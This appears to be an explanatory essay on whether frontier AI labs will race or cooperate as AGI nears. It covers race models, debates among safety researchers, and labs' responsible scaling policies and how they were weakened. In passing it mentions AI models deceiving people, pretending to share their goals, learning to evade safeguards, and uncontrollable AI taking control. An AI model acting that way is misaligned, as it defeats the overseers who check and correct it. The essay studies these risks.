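# Will frontier AI labs race each other or cooperate as AGI approaches?

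## Why competing labs might cut safety, and what cooperation would mean

A frontier lab is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Outside China, the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI). The Chinese labs include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Several of these companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some of their leaders continue to compete even though they say that competition to build AGI could push them to take dangerous risks.

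OpenAI is one of two labs that exist partly because their founders distrusted whoever was ahead. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. The Tech Emails Files, an online archive, reproduces a later email in which Musk's co-founders at OpenAI told him they shared his concern that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". In a November 2015 message that OpenAI has since published, Altman also proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

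Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, a vice president of research at OpenAI, left in late 2020 with his sister Daniela and other colleagues who, according to Fortune (2026), thought OpenAI was not focusing enough on safety. A Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima also cites quarrels over power and credit. The founders wrote in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that they started the company because they believed AI's impact might compare with that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and they were not confident that it would go well.

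### Racing and cooperating

A lab races when it gives up precautions, or the time they need, to reach a capability before its rivals do. When each lab does this because the others might, they are in a race to the bottom. A lab cooperates when it gives up some competitive advantage to improve safety across the industry, with or without a written agreement.

That definition covers acts that vary widely in difficulty. Sharing safety findings is the easiest. A lab that discovers a new way to trick models into giving dangerous instructions loses little by telling the others, unless the finding reveals how it trains its own. Adopting common standards, which OpenAI called for among the frontier labs in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), is harder. Tests and safeguards take time, and a lab that keeps to them is delayed even if a rival quietly ignores them. Slowing down together, or pacing,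 is harder still, because each lab has to hold back a model it could build and trust that its rivals are doing the same. The hardest act is to stop competing and help a rival, which means giving up the chance to reach AGI first. OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to do this for a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did. A company can share its findings freely and still refuse to slow down, so its willingness to share research is weak evidence of what it would do with a lead.

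### Why the approach of AGI sharpens the problem

In most software markets, the company that comes second can still be profitable. Labs have less reason to accept second place if they expect AGI to be worth more than any earlier product or to bring decisive power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how, when all parties place enormous value on being first, they have less time to make AI systems controllable, move money and people away from safety research, and become more secretive. The paper focuses mainly on the United States and China, but it also includes market competition among the pressures that could lead programmers to loosen restraints.

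Recursive self-improvement may raise the stakes further. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, use the term for a feedback loop in which AI systems help build their successors and each generation makes the next one better. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another. The gap would stay the same if both progressed at the same steady speed, but if each lab's speed depends on how good its current models are at research, the leading lab moves faster and its lead grows with every generation. A lab that expects this will treat the next few months as decisive and resent every week that a safety test takes.

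AI agents already do some of OpenAI's research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents finished, without human help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) notes that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

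Completing more tasks may not speed up research as a whole by the same amount. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance was the likely cause of most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI noted that METR had no controlled experiment to draw on. Yi and Gosai found that the full loop was still some way off. They tested 13 frontier models on 45 tasks from across AI research, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score. On pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge mass of data, no model averaged more than 6.2%. The loop could also run more slowly than the simple story suggests. OpenAI pointed out in September, in its earlier *Research acceleration* report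 (2026), that the tasks agents do worst become the bottleneck as agents take over the rest, and that computing power also limits progress. The writer Ramez Naam argues the sceptical side of the wider debate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

But labs act on what they expect, and OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the same September report, OpenAI wrote that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

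### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the wish to win can reduce safety even when nobody wants a disaster. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

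Take two labs that know each other's capabilities, with the follower a distance D behind. If the leader works at safety s, the follower can overtake only by dropping to a safety just below s − D, and a win on those terms is worth about s − D to it. If it holds back, the leader wins, and the follower can expect (1 − e)s. So it holds back as long as

s − D ≤ (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants all the safety it can have without losing the race. It therefore settles at D/e, or at 1 where D/e comes out higher than that.

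If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader must keep safety at or below 0.4 to stay ahead, which leaves at least a 60% risk of disaster. It would prefer to be more careful, but if it set safety at 0.6, the follower could win with safety just under 0.4. The follower's expected payoff would then be almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader finish. With the same enmity, a lead of 0.5 allows full safety. Lowering enmity to 0.25 also helps, because the original lead of 0.2 then allows safety of 0.8, a 20% risk. If the two labs are level, any enmity reduces safety to zero.

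The follower never wins in this version of the model, but having it close behind still reduces safety. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the other's last cut. Recursive self-improvement would have two opposing effects on safety. If coming second means falling ever further behind, a rival's victory looks worse, so e rises and safety drops at any given lead. But a lab that was already far ahead would have a large D and could be careful without losing the race. On this reasoning, the most dangerous period is while the leading labs are still close together.

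In the paper's model, risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a result that surprised the authors. For two teams at maximal enmity, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2 (so that skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution), the paper's formulas give a chance of disaster of zero when nobody knows anything, 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and 42% when everybody knows everything. A leader who sees a rival close behind knows that it has to cut precautions. But public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 50% if no team knows anything, 67% if capabilities are public, and 78% if each team knows only its own.

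Adding competitors usually raises the risk. When teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is maximal and skill has the wider spread, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%. This complicates the founding rationale of OpenAI and Anthropic, since people who start a safer lab because they distrust the existing ones also add a team to the race.

### What the model leaves out

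The model has no regulator. Suppose one required both labs in the first example, where enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, to keep safety at 0.5 or higher. The follower could not go below that, so the leader could set its safety at 0.7 without losing. Under competition alone, the leader's safety would be 0.4.

In the model, safety also never earns money. But Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* describes how Anthropic's emphasis on safety has helped it win over big business. If customers' trust made up for half of the speed lost to safety, the leader in the same example could set its safety level at 0.8. It is doubtful how far this incentive extends to catastrophic risk. A bank will pay for a chatbot that does not leak its data, but it has much less reason to pay for research into whether the next model might deceive its makers.

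The teams also choose their safety level only once and never deal with each other again. Economists have since built models with other features. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) lists several, including one with safety subsidies and one in which splitting the industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment, having seen what the other has done so far. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the best model stays within what that knowledge can handle. Once it goes beyond that, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

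Whether firms can keep racing or keep pacing themselves depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead. When the danger is low, only racing lasts, because the extra growth outweighs the risk to a firm. When the danger is high, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows, so all-out racing can't last but pacing can. In between, either can last. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety knowledge as a share of the firms' top speed. The middle range then runs from a risk rate of (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α.

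In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1, and the risk rate is 0.9. Measured against current profit, two firms that start level get 0.400 each if both pace forever and 0.345 each if both race forever, so both prefer that they pace. But if a leader slows down until its rival catches up and the rival never slows, the leader gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing immediately. Neither firm can reach the better outcome alone, and whether they pace or race depends on what each expects the other to do.

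Both firms in the model agree on how large the danger is, but real labs disagree about this. A lab that thought the danger was small would believe it was in the range where racing is the only stable outcome.

Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about whether information about rivals makes a race safer. They also studied firms that keep new models hidden for a while before deploying them. A firm can then run at full speed unnoticed and build a lasting lead before its rival responds. In much of the middle range, pacing survives only if the hidden period is short enough. The conclusions differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so they can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to decide how much safety to give up, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms move repeatedly and can respond to a breach. The sooner a firm sees a breach,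 the less its rival gains from it.

Labs revise their plans from month to month, so the repeated version of the model fits better. It supports the use of an embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor with employee-like access inside a lab, and Fudenberg and Koh name METR as a possible one. But firms in their model choose only how fast to go, while safety knowledge grows on its own. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that a lab keeps to the agreed speed but quietly does less testing, which an evaluator who tracked only capabilities would miss.

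## Three views: labs will race, labs can cooperate, racing is right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that AI developers will not stop in time on their own. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lab can make its AI as safe as it likes by going slower, but Yudkowsky thinks nobody yet knows how to build a superhuman AI that would leave people alive, at any speed a company would accept. AI took more than 60 years to get from the first proposals to the systems of 2023, and he wrote in TIME that March that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. If he is right, a lab that gives up three months of its lead for extra testing gains almost nothing.

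### One careless lab is enough

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, argued that dangerous AI would spread quickly. Because chips were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better algorithms, he expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If every large lab held back, that would only delay the danger, because weaker groups would eventually reach the same point. His usual example of a careless developer was Facebook's AI research lab, whose leaders he described as openly disdainful of AGI safety. A careful lab couldn't solve the problem by building something weak and harmless, because that wouldn't stop the next lab from building something dangerous. He concluded that the first group with a controllable AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that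 prevents everyone else from building an uncontrolled one. This gives labs a reason to race, because only a lab that is ahead could do it.

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the organisation from which METR grew, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that powerful AI could well take control away from people, and that countries would find it hard to coordinate on a policy of "don't build it". But he thinks the search for a pivotal act is misguided. A careful lab could use its systems to speed up safety research and to show other developers convincingly how dangerous an uncontrolled AI would be, and neither step has to solve the problem alone. He adds that governments would see a lab with the power to impose a pivotal act as a threat to their existence and respond accordingly.

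Yudkowsky also doubts that a lab would recognise the danger in time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a company five times as much money, but the top rung kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is. A company that has climbed four rungs unharmed has a strong commercial reason to try the fifth. *AGI Ruin* argues that developers have to succeed on the "first critical try", because failing with an AI that powerful would leave nobody alive to learn from the mistake.

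Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but he thinks labs can learn before it by studying deception and other failures in weaker models. Researchers in most fields work this way. He concedes that a company can probably sell valuable AI without solving alignment, so the market won't force it to, and he thinks this makes the task much harder for institutions.

Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, puts more weight on gradual progress. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he gave a very rough 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry most about the long-term future. He expected AI systems to fail in survivable ways first, and developers to fix the causes. But if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the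 chance of disaster at 70% or more. Shah and Yudkowsky later debated the subject at length in MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025, Shah still thought Yudkowsky's arguments made dangerous goals in AI plausible but not extremely likely.

Yudkowsky's case also rests on the people inside the labs. He wrote in TIME that many researchers expect a catastrophe but believe that others would carry on if they resigned: "And so they all think they might as well keep going." Resignations may make things worse, since the most worried people leave and the company replaces them with people who are less worried. Those who leave may also start a competitor, as the worried employees who left OpenAI did when they founded Anthropic.

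Shah told AI Impacts that the comparison with a nuclear stand-off is misleading. A nuclear power gains something from being able to hurt the other side, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt the developer that caused it. Even rivals who believed that the winner would take everything should therefore take fewer risks. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that this incentive isn't enough, because even teams that would much rather lose than cause a disaster cut their precautions when a rival is close behind. Shah's stronger argument is that the race probably has no end point, because capabilities keep improving and power would shift gradually. He would be surprised if the first human-level AI gave its owner anything close to a decisive advantage. A lab that believed this would have less to fear from coming second.

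Yudkowsky expects voluntary restraint to fail, so he wants governments to impose limits. In TIME, he proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for armed forces. Governments would track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, lowering the cap as algorithms improve. They would also be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. In their book, he and Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to agree to any of this. Christiano also thinks such a policy would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he considers it much more likely than Yudkowsky considers human survival.

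In March 2023, an open letter asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No lab paused, and Musk launched xAI that July. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. PauseAI, a protest group that started in spring 2023, campaigns for a pause by international treaty.

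### A pause with conditions

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares a lab near AGI to a runner racing through a minefield. A runner who goes too fast may set off a mine that kills everyone, and one who goes too slowly lets someone less careful take the lead. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if companies built advanced AI soon. He disclosed there that he is married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He has since joined Anthropic.

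He wrote that the world would pause at once if everyone shared his views, but he was unsure about a partial pause. If a government banned large training runs but not chipmaking or research into better algorithms, both would keep advancing, and AI could improve suddenly when the ban ended. A pause in only some countries could drive researchers to the others. And if a pause relied on developers' honesty, the most worried developers would drop out, so the least worried would be the ones building AI.

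Karnofsky and Christiano both promoted a compromise, the responsible scaling policy (RSP). METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a policy that states what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point continuing without better protections would be too dangerous. An RSP's core is a set of if-then commitments, which Karnofsky explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

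A lab first names a danger sign, or tripwire. Karnofsky's example is a model that could guide a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The lab then specifies the safeguards such a model would require. In this case, they would have to reliably prevent even a determined user from getting the advice and make it very unlikely that terrorists would obtain the model's files.

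Next the lab tests its models. It can't ask amateurs to build a real weapon, so it uses easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on the easy task is unlikely to manage the hard one, so the lab can carry on. If a model does well, the lab can bring in the safeguards before the real danger arrives. If the safeguards aren't ready, the lab doesn't release the model, and it probably also has to pause development.

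The commitments were meant to coordinate labs that disagree about the risk. A company that thinks dangerous models are decades away can sign the same text as one that expects them next year, because until such a model appears the promise requires little more than testing. Karnofsky hoped that developers would then compete to have good safeguards, and that governments would eventually make the tested version law for everyone. By September 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed policies, and sixteen companies had announced plans for something similar. The policies already differed in strictness. OpenAI ruled out releasing a model that it still rated "high" risk after safeguards, while Google DeepMind could choose safeguards case by case.

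The people who designed these policies, including METR, expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano guessed that very good policies, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold, and added that the public could reasonably object if private companies still caused a 1% risk of extinction. A reader called the tenfold figure "wild", arguing that the policies would probably lead to a pause of a few years at most. Christiano answered that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development", so his tenfold estimate depends on law as well as on the labs' promises.

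Siméon Campos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, criticized the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). In other dangerous industries, he argued, a company first states how much risk is acceptable, then estimates how likely and how severe each hazard is, and finally shows that the risk is below the limit. Anthropic's policy set no limit and used words such as "unlikely" without numbers. He worried that politicians would mistake the policy for adequate regulation.

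Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that people who demand an immediate pause seldom explain what would end it, whereas a good RSP sets out what would make a lab stop and what would let it start again. He also argued that labs would agree more readily to a pause that might come later than to one that began today, and that governments could then build on what the labs had accepted.

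Hubinger may well be right that this was the easiest pause to get companies to agree to. But Campos's objection matters most when a model nears the limit. If the limit is vague, the company decides for itself whether the model has crossed it, just when it would lose the most by stopping.

Others doubt that labs would recognise the signs at all. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, recommended if-then commitments, according to TIME's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. A reader objected that labs would still race up to the danger point and could only hope to stop in time. The post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists danger signs that a sensible person would have chosen in 2020, such as an AI that deceives people or pretends to share their goals. Models have since done everything on the list, or come close, so the post argues that companies should pause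 now.

Shah is hopeful about AI safety but puts little faith in companies' promises. He told 80,000 Hours that a company which wants to get out of a commitment "totally will just be able to do that". He also thinks binding promises can be unwise, because expert opinion can change. Two or three years before the interview, many safety researchers wanted to train models on more AI safety papers to make them better research assistants. By the time he spoke, they preferred to filter those papers out, partly because a misaligned model could learn from them how to evade its safeguards. Shah would rather have outside evaluators with real access judge what companies are actually doing. In 2026, after the interview, Anthropic published a third version of its policy that mostly dropped the word "commitment".

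### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders have another answer to the race to the bottom, a "race to the top." Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Other labs can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them, and public analysis of the risks helps society oversee the whole industry.

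Hiring is the most concrete mechanism. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which Amodei calls X. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few candidates do this, he writes, other companies almost always "become much more interested in X". He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

This plausibly works for a practice that researchers care about and a rival can easily copy. A rival that loses good engineers over the practice has a commercial reason to adopt it. But a long delay to a new model is hard for a rival to match, and many engineers want to work on the best model.

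Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the race to the top. The leading company can pull the others up with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He concedes that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this, but argues that its record still supports the strategy because it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His case depends, though, on the overall risk being lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist, and nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic.

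Anthropic's critics think it adds to the race. In a debate with Christiano in December 2022, Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, gave an AGI "race to the bottom" as one of his reasons for pessimism. A reader who replied to Christiano in 2023 argued that labs building ever larger models attract more investment in chips, and that Anthropic's policy lets it continue as long as its own staff and trustees think a catastrophe is unlikely. *Racing to the Precipice* gives the critics some support, because an extra competitor usually raises the risk in its model.

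In July 2025 Karnofsky told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he strongly rejected the common view that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them would like to slow down but each feels forced to race. If the other labs are racing because they want to, they would hardly slow down if Anthropic dropped out. But the same point weakens the case for voluntary cooperation. A lab racing out of fear might stop if its rivals did, but one that wants to race would take the lead, and only a law or a change of mind would stop it. Amodei now wants legislation to slow all the frontier labs.

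### The case for speed

Some people accept that the labs will race and think that they should. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI has no goals of its own and no wish to kill anyone. He was more afraid that a few large companies would persuade governments to protect them from competition, or that China would win. He concluded that big companies, start-ups and open-source developers should build as fast as they can, and that governments should use AI to defend against people who misuse it. Later that year, he wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because it would delay cures and other benefits. Effective accelerationism, an online movement whose best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, also favours faster AI development.

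Competition can protect people from misuse if the defenders' AI is at least as good as the attackers' and defence is feasible. It does not protect them from the uncontrollable AI that worries Yudkowsky, because several uncontrollable systems are no safer than one. Andreessen's case therefore holds only if he is right that AI will not have dangerous goals.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes that danger seriously and still wants the United States to win. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, that automated research could then produce a decade of progress in a year or less, and that the labs' security was so poor that China could steal their work. He expected the US government to take charge through a single national project. He argued that nobody could risk stopping to fix a safety problem with a rival a few months behind, but that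 with a comfortable lead the project could spend perhaps six months on one.

This is the argument for a large lead in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and a national project might also end the race among American labs. But greater enmity cancels out part of a lead in that model, and a government that announces it is racing for decisive power will probably alarm its rivals. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman similarly object that if superintelligence would bring overwhelming power, a race for it could provoke the other side into war.

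Meta made a different case, for open weights, meaning model files that anyone can download and run. Mark Zuckerberg argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that open weights keep power from concentrating in a few companies and let outsiders inspect models for faults. He thought closing models would not keep the technology from China, because its spies could steal them. The main objection, given in the Carnegie Endowment paper, is that anyone who has a model's weights may be able to undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

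Zuckerberg also wrote in 2024 that open releases did not hurt Meta's revenue, because selling access to models was not its business. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In April 2026 the company released a model called Muse Spark without its weights, though it hoped to open-source later versions. Open weights can spread power only while the companies that make the best models are willing to release them.

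Yudkowsky, Christiano and Karnofsky all think the danger is serious and that voluntary promises alone won't contain it. They disagree about how much the labs can do before governments step in, which depends largely on two questions of fact. One is whether a lab keeps a safety promise when a rival is about to overtake it. The other is whether the leading developers could slow down together, with enough checking that none has to take the others' word.

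## Whether labs keep safety promises when rivals press them

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The most demanding promise any lab has made is OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. In its Charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

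This assist clause leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival shares its values, is careful enough and is likely to succeed. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause or explained who would make those judgements. In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause, along with a cap on investors' returns, as evidence that the company's structure gave it the right incentives. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025.

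OpenAI has not necessarily broken the clause by never using it, since it can argue that no careful rival has yet come close enough to AGI. But the clause covers only a project that gets close "before we do". When the leading labs are a few months apart, OpenAI will usually be about as close to AGI as a rival that is two years away, so the promise would seldom apply in a tight race, when it would matter most.

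OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when the company will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. That could mean a joint pause, but it is not a promise to stop competing. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) noted that the text no longer mentioned stepping aside for another project. OpenAI did not repeal the Charter, which was still on its website in June, but the company's tone about competition has changed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

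### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was easier to test because it depended on Anthropic's own models. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, the company committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the commitment that way. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and to make the model's files harder to steal.

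The first real test came in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed ASL-3 protections. It applied them, as it had promised in its safety policy. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters for dangerous requests, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

Anthropic had also been loosening the terms. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. On 14 May, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, it decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that weapons misuse was more likely to come from the many users who might get past its filters. This reasoning is plausible, but the standard doesn't bind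 Anthropic tightly if the company can rewrite it a week before having to meet it.

Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote exceptions that let them change their own safeguards if a rival is careless. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's RSP. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

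On 24 February 2026 Anthropic went further and replaced the 2023 promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and does not commit Anthropic to taking the industry-wide measures alone. Instead, Anthropic sets public safety goals, which it grades but does not treat as binding, and publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outsiders must review some of those reports.

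In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay, but only under certain conditions. The promise covers "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models able to compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will also delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If only one rival adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

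No promise covers the situation that worries people most, in which several labs are close together in the race and at least one is careless. Anthropic's position resembles the leader's in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy itself that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

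Critics called the change a broken promise, and Anthropic's own wording supports them. The company wrote that the earlier policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the commitment before any rival had forced it to choose. The post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that the company's defence ignores many possible effects of a lone pause. For example, a leading company that stopped would give governments unusually strong evidence that it meant its warnings. Whether governments would act on that evidence in time is guesswork, and so is Anthropic's prediction that other developers would simply speed ahead.

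Anthropic's stated reasons also included problems that would have strained the old policy even without a rival. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model was dangerous, because models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but a longer laboratory trial had given ambiguous results. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the security that later levels might require was beyond any single company, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strictest standard "currently not possible".

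In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep in practice, but worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI also noted that the new reports and goals still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company did meet one goal almost three months early, in October 2026, when it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters.

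Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix did not cover, a change it called mostly a clarification. Later that month it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, changed the test for automated research. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if progress were much faster than it would be without AI tools but no faster overall than before.

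In November, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that, according to a document published a day earlier, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met it. The statements are compatible because the first concerns the direction of the company's research and the second concerns a single model. Even after crossing the threshold, Anthropic has to delay only if it also has a clear lead or can show that its competitors are safe.

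### Promises the labs made together

Joint promises should be easier to keep, because each company knows its rivals have made the same promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models before release, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their systems could do. Nine more companies joined later.

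Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Because the scoring covers only disclosure, a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. OpenAI scored highest while competing as hard as anyone, so the results don't support a simple claim that rivalry ruins compliance.

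The commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 were stricter. Sixteen companies, later twenty, promised to define intolerable levels of risk and publish a safety policy before the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risk below those levels. METR counted twelve companies with published policies in March 2025, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The French lab Mistral and the Chinese lab Zhipu had signed but were not on METR's list. xAI had only a draft by the deadline, missed its own May date for a final version, and published one in August.

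Publishing a safety policy was easier than keeping to it. Anthropic also signed the Seoul promise, but in 2026 it decided to make delays depend on its competitors, which is hard to reconcile with that promise. The Seoul text made no exception for careless rivals, but it also had no means of enforcement.

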